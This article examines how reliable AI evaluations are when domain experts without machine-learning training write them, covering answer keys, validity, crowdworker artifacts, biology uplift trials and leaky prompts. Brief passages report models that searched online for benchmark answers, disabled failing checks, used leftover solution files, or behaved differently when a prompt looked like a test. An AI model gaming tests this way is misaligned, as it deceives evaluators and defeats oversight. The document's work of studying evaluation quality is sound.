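# How reliable are AI evaluations written by domain experts without machine-learning training

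## What an AI evaluation consists of and who writes one

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI system, with a rule for scoring the responses, to support a claim about the system. Hospitals and ministries use evaluations to choose between products, while developers and government institutes also use them to judge whether a model could help someone do harm. Most current evaluations concern large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Engineers build LLMs by machine learning (ML), which means fitting the system's internal parameters to very large amounts of data. An evaluation published for others to reuse is usually called a benchmark.

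An engineer can know how to build an LLM without knowing which replies would hurt a patient or insult a community. Developers and institutes therefore have experts in those subjects write much of their evaluations, and many of these experts have never trained a model. It is hard to tell whether this makes the evaluations worse, partly because an evaluation has several parts and one author rarely controls them all.

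### One item and its parts

Suppose a hospital asks a pharmacist to write a test of whether a chatbot can answer patients' questions about their medicines. One item (a single question or task) might be a message from a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol, has just been given clarithromycin for a chest infection, and asks whether it is safe to take both. Taking both is unsafe because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the build-up can destroy muscle tissue.

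| Part | In the pharmacist's item |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The patient's message, plus any standing instructions that the chatbot receives before it |
| Answer key | A correct response advises against the combination, names muscle damage as the risk and sends the patient back to the prescriber |
| Grader | A second pharmacist, a program that looks for key words, or another LLM that compares the response with the key |
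| Run settings | The version of the chatbot, its access to web search, the number of attempts, the degree of randomness in its output |
| Claim | "This chatbot gives patients safe advice on drug interactions" |

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of test-writing at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, advises that if the key requires two points, the question must ask for two. The pharmacist's key breaks that rule because the patient asked only whether the combination was safe. A chatbot that replied "No, call your doctor before you take the next simvastatin" would lose marks for leaving out the muscle damage. This is a mistake in test-writing, and knowledge of ML would not have prevented it.

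Writing the answer key and grading the responses are also separate jobs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels the test material beforehand, from the evaluator, who judges the system's output. The pharmacist may write a very good key and have no part in the grading.

A pharmacist writing an evaluation is least likely to think of the run settings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists several that change results. These include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the company that hosts the model, since two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A score therefore applies only to a model under particular settings, and it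 is hard to check if the report leaves them out.

The last part of an evaluation is the claim it supports. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe how a task represents a phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In the hospital's evaluation, the phenomenon (the "construct", in the language of psychological testing) is safe advice to patients, the task is replying to written messages, and the metric is the share of replies that the grader accepts.

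### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other graders, items or runs. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

The pharmacist, short of time, might replace the patient messages with 200 multiple-choice questions from a licensing exam, each on the harm that two named drugs do together. This test could be very reliable. A program marks the answers, so graders cannot disagree, and the chatbot might score 96% on both Monday and Friday, and again at a second hospital. But real patients forget to mention the tablets they bought at the supermarket, and they do not know that there is an interaction to ask about. A chatbot could score 96% without ever asking what else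 the patient takes. The score would support a claim about exam knowledge, but the hospital wanted to know whether the chatbot was safe, and repeating the test would not show that.

Published benchmarks have the same problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. Reliability is a precondition for validity, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, but a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

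A single score can also combine several different qualities. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) splits the "success" of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) into three parts: handling the task, respecting the policy, and deciding correctly whether to commit to an action. A hospital chatbot could likewise get the pharmacology right but break the hospital's rule on referring patients to a doctor.

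### Three groups of authors

Researchers use crowdworkers to produce large amounts of evaluation material. They hire them per task through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and select them mainly on their record of following instructions. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), a study of sentence-writing for language-understanding datasets, admitted workers in the United States with approval rates of at least 98% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks, then kept 121 of the 155 who took a writing test. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) required an undergraduate degree and paid participants on Prolific $4 for a text-comparison task that took a median of 15 minutes, or about $16 an hour.

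Paying people for correct answers can backfire. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus per correct answer to set a human comparison score, and found that some typed short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. Crowdworkers usually lack both subject knowledge and ML training, though the people hiring them often do not know their backgrounds. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes about 40,000 attempts by crowdworkers, whose expertise was unknown, to make models misbehave.

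Domain specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and biologists, decide what counts as correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, or about 185 criteria per physician. The same survey identifies cost as the basic limit on this approach. Specialists also wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic problems. Some projects pay by the hour, but publications seldom mention the terms.

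Specialists usually don't see the whole evaluation. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers judged whether an LLM's answer covered each legal issue and predicted the right conclusion. They did not know how their labels would be turned into the final score. This kept them from steering the result, but it also meant they could not object to the formula.

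Participants in public red-teaming, organised events where members of the public try to make a model misbehave and submit what they find, contribute experience that engineers and professionals may lack. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports a small research version, in which twenty people from groups targeted by stereotypes each spent up to 45 minutes attacking a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Participants of this kind usually follow their own hunches, with no common set of tasks or scoring rule, so 52 out of 82 is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Many participants in public events are volunteers, and pay is rarely well documented.

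### What machine-learning training would add

Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* that writing a benchmark takes four kinds of expertise that one person almost never has: the subject itself, ML engineering, statistics, and the software operations that keep a test running. They are promoting their own benchmark platform and offer no measurements, but the list is sensible. People described as having "no ML training" often lack several of these skills.

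The ML part of writing an evaluation consists of a few habits of suspicion, such as expecting a model to find shortcuts. NAAIMES mentions models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. A prompt's wording can also offer a shortcut, and a prompt that looks like a test may change the model's behaviour.

Newcomers also tend to overlook sampling variation. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot a question once and passes it for a good answer has seen only one of many possible responses. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in five, a tester will miss the fault four times out of five with a single try, and about one time in three with five tries. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generate five answers per question and average the grades.

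Elicitation is the choice of instructions, tools and settings that draw out what a model can do. An evaluator who adjusts the instructions while watching the score on the final items will end up with an inflated score. NAAIMES calls for three separate sets of items: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. With 200 items, the pharmacist would have to set aside 40 to 60 for that final set. A model can also score higher on questions that have leaked into its training data than it would on new ones, so evaluators usually keep the questions or answers private.

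The official guidance on AI evaluations is not written for domain experts such as pharmacists. NIST, the US standards agency, lists technical staff as the primary audience for its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it explicitly leaves out how to build one.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest look at what developers and domain experts each lack. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers used online advice to draft marking criteria for an LLM grader, but found their draft too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with teaching consultants. The consultants could recognise good advice, but kept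 judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One said it was hard to remember that the LLM was evaluating the chatbot while the consultants were evaluating the criteria. The distinction became clearer once they saw sample scores with the grader's explanations. They made only small edits because they could not change a criterion and see how the scores changed.

The developers had a different blind spot. Their technical lead suspected that a criterion on which most scores were perfect might be unimportant, because it did not separate the two models being compared. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a hospital that followed the same rule would drop a safety requirement as soon as every candidate model met it. The study covered one team and had no comparison group, so it can illustrate these gaps but not show how common they are.

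ML training does not guarantee a sound test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading ML and language-processing conferences, where most authors presumably have such training, though the review did not record it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that many benchmarks are largely useless, but the counts don't establish that, because a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown it. Of 39 papers that released multiple-choice benchmarks, 23% reported no quality control, according to *BenchMarker* (2026). In a user study of *ChainForge* (2023), a tool for comparing prompts, even a few people with AI expertise had trouble moving from casual trial and error to a systematic test.

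### Comparing authors with and without the training

No published study appears to have taken a group of specialists, taught a random half of them ML, and had everyone write the same evaluation. The closest is *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), a trial that randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing reading-comprehension questions. One group only wrote questions, another also had to explain its answers, and the other two followed protocols named Crowd and Expert. The trial varied the support writers received but not their training, so it can help someone decide how to organise the work but doesn't show whom to hire.

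Most other studies audit finished tests for wrong answer keys or leaked questions, and rarely report whether the question writers knew any ML. *NICE* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, is unusual in stating its requirements for question writers. They needed graduate training in psychology, AI or a related field, three years' experience, and hands-on use of at least three mainstream AI tools. These requirements still don't show whether a writer had ML training, since both psychologists and AI researchers could qualify and using AI tools doesn't require knowing how models learn.

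Calling someone an expert does not specify their qualifications. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on the development of ML systems that refer to experts or non-experts. In 51 there were no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert, and for 29 the reviewers could not infer any from the rest of the paper. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When papers did give a basis, it was mostly a degree, a certificate or a job, although other knowledge can matter more. In one case that Díaz and Smith cite, community members who labelled tweets for signs of coming violence caught details about gangs that social-work graduate students had missed. Experts took part in more than one phase of development in 18 papers, and helped to formulate the problem in four instances. The review covers ML development in general,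 and its search caught only papers with such terms in the title, so the proportions may not carry over to evaluations. They are still a good reason to ask what the experts behind any "expert-written" test had studied and which parts they wrote.

Without a controlled comparison, the kind of flaw in an evaluation is the best clue to its cause. If a model scores well because the questions and answers were on a public web page, the author probably lacked ML knowledge. If the answer key requires points that the question didn't call for, the author may have had little experience writing tests. If the key contains a wrong dose that any second pharmacist would have caught, nobody reviewed it.

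## Deciding what the test must show about risk

A hospital wants to know whether its chatbot will hurt patients, and a government institute that tests a model on virology wants to know whether the model makes a biological attack more likely. Neither can find out by causing the harm, so both have to infer the risk from a test score. The pharmacist or virologist who writes the test questions is an expert on some steps of that inference but not others.

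### The chain from a score to a risk

The argument that a test result shows a risk of deliberate misuse depends on four claims. The first is that the test items measure a skill, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The second is that people need that skill for a real task. The third is that this task currently stops people who would otherwise do harm. The fourth is that a person with bad intentions and little training could get this help from the model and act on it.

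The same chain applies to accidents, except that the danger now comes from the model's mistakes. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives unsafe advice on 30 of the pharmacist's 200 items, a 15% failure rate. Patients come to harm only if they ask about those drug combinations, follow the advice, and nothing else catches the error. If the pharmacy's dispensing software already blocks clarithromycin for anyone who takes simvastatin, the 15% rate overstates the danger. But the software offers no protection if patients mostly ask about tablets they buy at the supermarket, because it doesn't check those purchases.

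| Link | What a specialist can vouch for | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The items sample the skill | The questions are correct and cover the subject | The model isn't using a shortcut, and its score holds up on new items |
| The skill matters to a real task | Practitioners use this knowledge, and use it often | People who lack the skill fail at the task for that reason |
| The task is a bottleneck | Trained people find this step hard | Who might attempt harm, what else stops them, which other routes they have |
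| A real user would get the help | A good answer contains these points | Trials with the relevant kind of user and a comparison group without the model |

Specialists are most useful for judging whether a test measures a skill that matters in practice. A working virologist knows whether a question covers something that comes up in the lab or only in exams. She is much worse at predicting what a beginner would do with the answer, because she has not been a beginner for many years.

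Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four links in the chain, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion.

Ruling out a risk with a low score takes a shorter argument than establishing one with a high score. If a model cannot answer questions that any competent helper would have to answer, it cannot be much help with the task. Evaluators can conclude this without studying users or bottlenecks, provided the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model. They could use biology tests to rule out danger in this way while models did badly on them. Models now beat most specialists on several of these tests, and arguing from a high score to a risk does require studying users and bottlenecks.

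Bean and colleagues found no argument for even the first link in almost half of the benchmarks they reviewed. Tests for stereotyping were an early case. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that compared a model's behaviour on paired sentences. Crowdworkers had written the sentences in two of them. Some pairs expressed no recognisable stereotype, and others differed in ways unrelated to the social group in question, so a model's choice between the sentences could not show whether it stereotyped anyone. Better writers would have solved only part of the problem, because the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they were measuring. The designers were language-processing researchers, so they did not lack ML training.

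### What specialists, lay users and a model look for

Deciding what a test must show requires deciding what a good answer is, and people define a good answer differently. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, eight lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of the dietitians or teachers had written criteria for judging an LLM before.

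In a 90-minute interview, each participant worked through three requests to a chatbot. In one request, a person who wants to control their blood sugar asks whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal is a good choice. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the request, then read answers from three models and revised the criteria or added to them. GPT-4o went through the same two stages.

The dietitians included numbers in their criteria. One required the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user's criterion called for "high fiber foods", and GPT-4o's called for "potential cereal substitutions". The dietitians also considered what information the chatbot lacked. Three of the five wanted it to ask a man who hoped to lose weight about his goals, such as how much he wanted to lose and by when. The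 pharmacist's multiple-choice test would not show whether a chatbot asks such questions.

Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer. They asked for short replies, a summary in plain words, reasons for each recommendation and the prices of alternatives. Those who had used a tutor wanted diagrams, which no teacher requested, and wanted the chatbot to point out the student's mistakes. All five teachers wrote a criterion about accuracy at the first stage, but only one of the four tutored users did, and a second added one later.

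GPT-4o mostly turned phrases from the request into criteria. When the request mentioned blood sugar, GPT-4o required the answer to address blood sugar. It also required the evaluation of the cereal to seem objective, while a dietitian wanted the chatbot to state that the cereal was a poor choice. But GPT-4o also required explanations to suit the student's school year, a criterion that every human in the mathematics group missed.

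Dietitians wrote more criteria than lay users, but mathematics teachers wrote slightly fewer. Across the three requests, dietitians averaged 22 criteria before seeing any answers and 26 afterwards, while lay users averaged 21 at both stages. In mathematics, teachers averaged 14 and then 19, and lay users 15 and then 20. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that specialists in both fields wrote more criteria than lay users, but their own averages support this only for dietitians.

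Each group had only four or five people, so these are tendencies at best, and no one checked whether the dietitians' criteria were better at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. A criterion can be precise and still be bad. For example, the rule about fibre and protein would fail a chatbot that sensibly suggested plain porridge without quoting percentages. The study does suggest that dietitians' criteria concern whether the advice is right for the condition, while lay users' criteria concern whether a patient could follow it. If only dietitians wrote the test, correct advice that no patient understood could pass.

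Criteria also depend on whether their author has already read the AI's answers. Some lay users added a criterion about drinking enough water after reading an answer that mentioned it, and so did GPT-4o. Such criteria partly describe the answers their author saw. One specialist, however, did not realise that allergens mattered until noticing that an answer omitted them. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that specialists write their criteria before seeing any output, though they had not yet tried this workflow in practice. Specialists who then read some outputs and keep any added criteria on a separate list would get the benefits of both approaches.

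Participants also often struggled to state criteria that someone else could apply, even though they could say what they liked or disliked in an answer. Both the specialists and the lay users had this gap in test-writing skill.

### Errors that specialists miss

Someone who knows what the right answer contains can still overlook the mistakes that LLMs typically make. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied NASA scientists and engineers as they judged a system that answers questions about research papers. The scientists asked about papers they had written themselves, so few people could have been better placed to spot errors.

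Two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a model developer who specializes in language processing then labelled the errors separately. Of the 49 resulting labels, the scientists and the developer shared 20. The developer alone used 14, mostly about extracting information and handling different formats. The scientists alone used 15, which dealt more with scholarly quality and whether a reader would be misled. One answer described how a set of microphones was tested but left out the first main test, from which the engineers had learned most. The developer noted a lack of detail, while the scientist saw that the answer got the project's history wrong.

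The researchers sorted these labels into a schema of error patterns, which grew to 20 patterns by the end of the study. Ten other scientists then tested it. Each read answers to 12 questions about their own papers, first commenting freely and then going through a 34-question checklist based on the schema. Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper, but only one noticed invented or garbled references, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight noticed such references according to the study's results table, although its text names only five.

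Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know how often LLMs invent references and did not have time to check them. The first problem is a gap in ML knowledge that a page of questions can fill. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist, because everyone used it on answers they had already read once. The system also ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, so we can't infer from its errors how many current systems would make. The scientists' failure to anticipate such errors is more likely to persist, because a specialist who lists possible failures from experience with human colleagues will leave out those that no human colleague would commit.

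The scientists found the checklist tiring. It also left out failures inside the system, such as not finding the relevant passage, because recognising them takes knowledge of LLMs that the researchers did not expect the scientists to have.

### How a test drifts away from its task

A team may know what it wants to measure but end up measuring something easier. Szymanski and colleagues saw this happen in the teaching-chatbot project. The developers first hoped to record real consultations between lecturers and teaching consultants as a standard for good advice. But recording required consent and might have put lecturers off, so they staged conversations with four volunteers instead. There were too few of these conversations, and cleaning the transcripts took too much work.

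Next, the developers built a program that simulated a lecturer, and 18 consultants typed replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. An LLM checked whether the simulated lecturer asked realistic questions, using criteria a member of the development team had written. The team then generated 1,000 artificial dialogues from this material to train the chatbot, but had no time to evaluate them directly.

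Each of these decisions was sensible given the time and money available, but together they removed much of what makes the job hard. One consultant explained that lecturers sometimes arrive in a vulnerable position and need to trust that the conversation will stay confidential. The simulated lecturer had no career at risk, and another consultant found that its problems became repetitive. The consultants could vouch for each reply they typed, but this did not establish whether the collection as a whole resembled their work.

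The developers also asked the consultants to score whole conversations against the agreed criteria, but the consultants found it too tedious. The developers then did the scoring themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how a consultant would judge. Someone who was correctly told that experts had helped design the evaluation might wrongly assume that experts had also scored the conversations. A commissioner can guard against this mistake by asking what the team first planned to collect and what it actually used.

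### Biology: strong answers and a laboratory trial

The reasoning from test scores to risk has been tested harder in biology than in most fields. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Specialists had written the questions for the Virology Capabilities Test. The model only answered questions, with no beginner and no laboratory involved. Its score gave reason to worry that such a model could coach a beginner through work that normally takes years of training, but did not show that it could. The few earlier studies of laboratory work were small or short.

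Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were assigned to a group.

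The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, and were told only the goal of each task. The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
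|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main outcome, the group with LLMs did slightly worse, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the result does not show that LLMs had no effect.

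The other figures suggest some benefit. The LLM group did better at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, and the difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended regularly. That result deserves caution because it is one of several comparisons and excludes everyone who gave up. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model. It produced the pooled estimate of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help on a typical task of this kind. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

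The researchers also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the LLM group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. A group that starts well will therefore lead on most of the steps that follow.

### Two readings of the trial

On one reading, question tests overstate the risk. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in their own technical vocabulary, while readers take the scores as a forecast of how useful the model would be to novices. A virologist who writes "why did this fail?" has already picked out the relevant facts and described them correctly, and so has unintentionally done part of the user's work. A beginner in the laboratory would have to notice that something is wrong, work out what to mention, and recognise a bad answer.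 This is a flaw in how the test is written, and more training in biology or ML would not fix it.

The participants' behaviour fits this reading. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to see the models as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that lacking them was a disadvantage. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

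The contrast is sharper in a second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices had eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also beat specialists without LLMs on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

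The models in the two trials came from the same generation, and several were identical, so the age of the models can't explain why the benefit looked so much larger on computer-based tasks. The type of task is the obvious possible explanation, but the trials differed in other ways too. One measured the benefit as a ratio of accuracies on questions and the other as a ratio of completed laboratory tasks, which are different quantities. Zhang and colleagues also had only 57 participants. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without LLMs, while 47 with scientific backgrounds mostly did a single task each, and some participants had experience testing language models.

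Even on tasks done at a computer, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A test that questions the model directly therefore overstates what a novice would get from it, at least until people become better at using the models.

The opposing reading is that the laboratory trial was too small and its models are now too old. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. With the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect.

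In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, added an argument based on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked at how participants chose components from a list, a step that takes no manual skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the LLM group with the right choice. But many of them had requested several components, and the scoring rule gave full credit for a list that contained the right ones.

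According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the manual part from 21% to as much as 41%, which suggests that bad advice from the models held people back, as did poor manual skill. The true rate for the whole group could be lower, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

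Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the laboratory trial. But the evidence concerns the quality of advice and was collected at a computer, where models already looked strong in 2025. No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

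The two readings are compatible. Specialist-written questions probably did exaggerate what a beginner could achieve with a mid-2025 model, though the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit even then. Current models score well and give better advice, but a commissioner has no laboratory result for them. That evidence would justify precautions and a new trial, but not a claim that novices can now do the work.

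Better test items can close some of the gap without a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because older ones rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Such items strengthen the link between the skill and the real task, but they still test an AI agent by itself, so they can't replace a trial with users.

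### From help in the laboratory to harm

The trial also showed that people who know a field well can be wrong about which steps stop a beginner and how much a model would help. Consultations with experts and pilot tests had made the laboratory work look easier than the novices found it. But far more participants managed to grow cells than the planners had anticipated, even though this depends on know-how that people traditionally learn from a mentor. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

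Those misjudgements bear on the bottleneck link, about which specialists disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that inexperience gives little protection, because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, failure on a demanding sequence of tasks is not very reassuring, and the better results in growing cells matter more than their place among the secondary outcomes suggests.

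Laboratory experience helps experts judge how hard a technique is, but it is a weaker basis for judging which route an attacker would choose or what obstacles besides lack of skill the attacker would face. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their trial cannot show whether those steps would stop a beginner who had mastered the rest. Evidence on these questions has to come from people who study past attacks, supply controls and the behaviour of attackers.

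The available numbers linking laboratory help to actual harm are forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered the possibility that a future repeat of the trial would find a fivefold increase in success with LLMs. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's answers, but people who read each other's answers may converge whether or not they are right. The forecast starts from a measured effect on people in a laboratory, so a commissioner who has only a score on a question test would first have to estimate that effect.

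## Writing questions that do not give themselves away

A score is evidence about a model only if the model had to work out its own answers. A leaky prompt undermines this because its wording reveals the answer, pushes the model towards one response, or shows the model that it is taking a test. The pharmacist could easily write prompts with any of these flaws.

| Leak | Harmless example | Why the score misleads |
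|---|---|---|
| The options reveal the key | "What can happen if a patient takes simvastatin with clarithromycin? (A) Hair loss. (B) Deafness. (C) Muscle damage, because clarithromycin slows the removal of simvastatin from the body. (D) Weight gain." | C is the longest option and the only one that mentions the drugs, so a model can pick it without knowing any pharmacology |
| The wording forces the behaviour | "My doctor fusses too much. Just tell me in one line that I can take both." | A reassuring reply may only show that the chatbot follows instructions |
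| The wording reveals a test | "Patient 07, male, 64. Simvastatin 40 mg nocte. New Rx clarithromycin 500 mg bd. State the interaction and its mechanism." | No patient writes like this, and the chatbot may take more care than it would with a patient |

The hospital can fairly use the demand for reassurance to test whether the chatbot gives in to patients who press for it, as some do. But a failure on this item doesn't show how the chatbot responds to patients who ask an open question, and the same limit applies to the leading prompts in a public red-teaming challenge in Singapore. Instructions about the format of the answer can also decide the result. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that multiple-choice scores on hazardous questions mainly measure knowledge, not whether a model would refuse.

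Open-ended questions can reveal the answer too. A patient who asks "Can I take both, or will it damage my muscles?" has named the danger the chatbot was supposed to raise. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots leave out critical information, screened its draft questions for this fault. In its tally, 400 drafts were plausible as questions from a non-expert, but only 362 were free of hints about the risk.

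### Crowdworkers' habits

Much of the early evidence on questions that give away their answers comes from datasets that crowdworkers wrote for language-processing researchers. For one of these, SNLI, each worker read a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote one sentence about it that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. A model then had to classify each sentence as one of the three.

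Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw the captions. The task should be impossible without the caption, and always choosing the most common label would be right about 34% of the time. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied successor.

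It could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. To write a false sentence, they often added a word like "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. For a possible one, they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentence longer. For a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a number. The researchers who designed the task had ML training, but they had probably encouraged some of these habits themselves. Their instructions included a worked example with the sentences "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and both patterns turned up across the dataset.

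The clues also inflated the scores of much better models. The best of three systems that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 86.5% on all of SNLI but 72.7% on the items that the caption-blind classifier got wrong. Those items may also be harder for legitimate reasons, so the leaks may not explain the whole gap. The problem extended beyond two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that saw only half of each item beat the most-common-label baseline in six of ten datasets.

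Deleting the questions that give away their answers does not reliably solve the problem. If an author removes every false sentence that contains "no", the remaining sentences with that word will all be true or possible, and a model can use that pattern to guess. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers, or flagging overused patterns while people are still writing.

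Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the items. In one, a model could recognise the five most productive writers with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.76 and 0.91. In another, OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test items came from writers who had written none of the training data. For the most productive writers, adding a small share of their items to the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points in both datasets, so their questions were not simply harder. The third and largest dataset showed little of this effect.

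Those models had trained on thousands of items by the same writers, while a hospital's chatbot was not trained on the pharmacist's other questions. Her habits become a problem when the hospital uses most of her items to tune the chatbot's instructions and keeps the rest for the final score, because the tuning can adapt the chatbot to her style. Geva and colleagues recommend different writers for training and test items. For the same reason, a second pharmacist could write the final set.

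### Clues in specialists' questions

Specialists also write questions that contain clues to the answer. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of 3,668 specialist-written multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers use it to estimate how much dangerous knowledge a model has and whether an attempt to remove that knowledge worked. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%.

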